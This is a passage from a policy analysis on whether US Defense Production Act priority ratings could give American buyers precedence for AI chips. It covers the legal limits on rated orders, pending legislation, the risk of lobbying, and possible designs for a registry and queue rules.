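But a defence rating does not put US buyers in general ahead of Chinese buyers. The 200 chips for the radar could come from an American hospital's order as easily as from an order in Shenzhen. If the government rated many orders, US companies without a rating could wait longer than before.

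### Rated orders for civilian AI companies

The government could try to use ratings for civilian AI. It would approve an AI computing programme, decide which companies' projects supported it, and let those companies put a rating on their chip orders. Nvidia would then have to serve them before its unrated customers, and the rating would pass to server makers and to memory factories in the United States. The rating could also reach TSMC's plant in Arizona, but it would not bind the company's factories in Taiwan, so Nvidia could not use it to force them to make more chips.

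The law would be an obstacle to giving US buyers priority. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the President may use these powers where necessary or appropriate "to promote the national defense". He must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise cause appreciable hardship in the civilian market. An AI laboratory that works for the Pentagon might qualify, but a company that makes shopping software would do so only under a very broad reading of national defence.

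Congress could write a wider test for which orders can be rated. It has already done so for energy, where the government can rate orders that help to maximize domestic supplies. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), published on 4 December, sets up the department's procedure for such orders. A similar clause for computing would be simple to draft, but H.R. 7688, a bill to renew the Defense Production Act, would instead allow ratings only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April.

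The Act is an unreliable basis for a permanent chip rule. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. It was due to expire again on 30 September 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another short extension in its text for the stopgap law.

The larger drawback is the discretion it gives officials. If a rating moved a buyer up the queue by several months, every AI company would lobby for one. Large companies would probably do best, because they already have offices in Washington and defence contracts. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have already stretched the meaning of national defence to turn the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

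*Pentagon soll erwogen haben, Nvidia mit dem Defense Production Act zu Huangs* (Dobler, 2026) relays a Washington Post story that Pentagon officials considered using the Act to press Nvidia to bring Huang back as chief executive. The account is second-hand and describes only something officials considered. Even so, a chip seller or buyer would have reason to worry about giving the same officials control over the order in which companies receive chips.

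S. 3150 avoids this by barring officials from choosing among American buyers. It could still copy the parts of the defence system that need little discretion. If BIS kept a register of approved buyers, each buyer could put its registration number on its orders, much as a contractor adds a rating. Sellers could have a fixed period to accept or refuse an order in writing, so BIS would have evidence if they turned away a small company. A help desk modelled on special priorities assistance could take complaints while the chips were still in the country.

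The rule for settling conflicts would be harder to copy. If the order with the earliest required delivery date went first, every start-up would ask for immediate delivery. The defence system forbids agencies to use a rating to get goods sooner, or in larger quantities, than national defence requires, and a military programme usually has a schedule that officials can check the date against. For a start-up, an official would have to decide whether its business plan justified, say, 400 chips in June, and would again be choosing among American buyers. To avoid that, a priority rule would need a cruder test, such as serving orders by the date the buyer paid its deposit.
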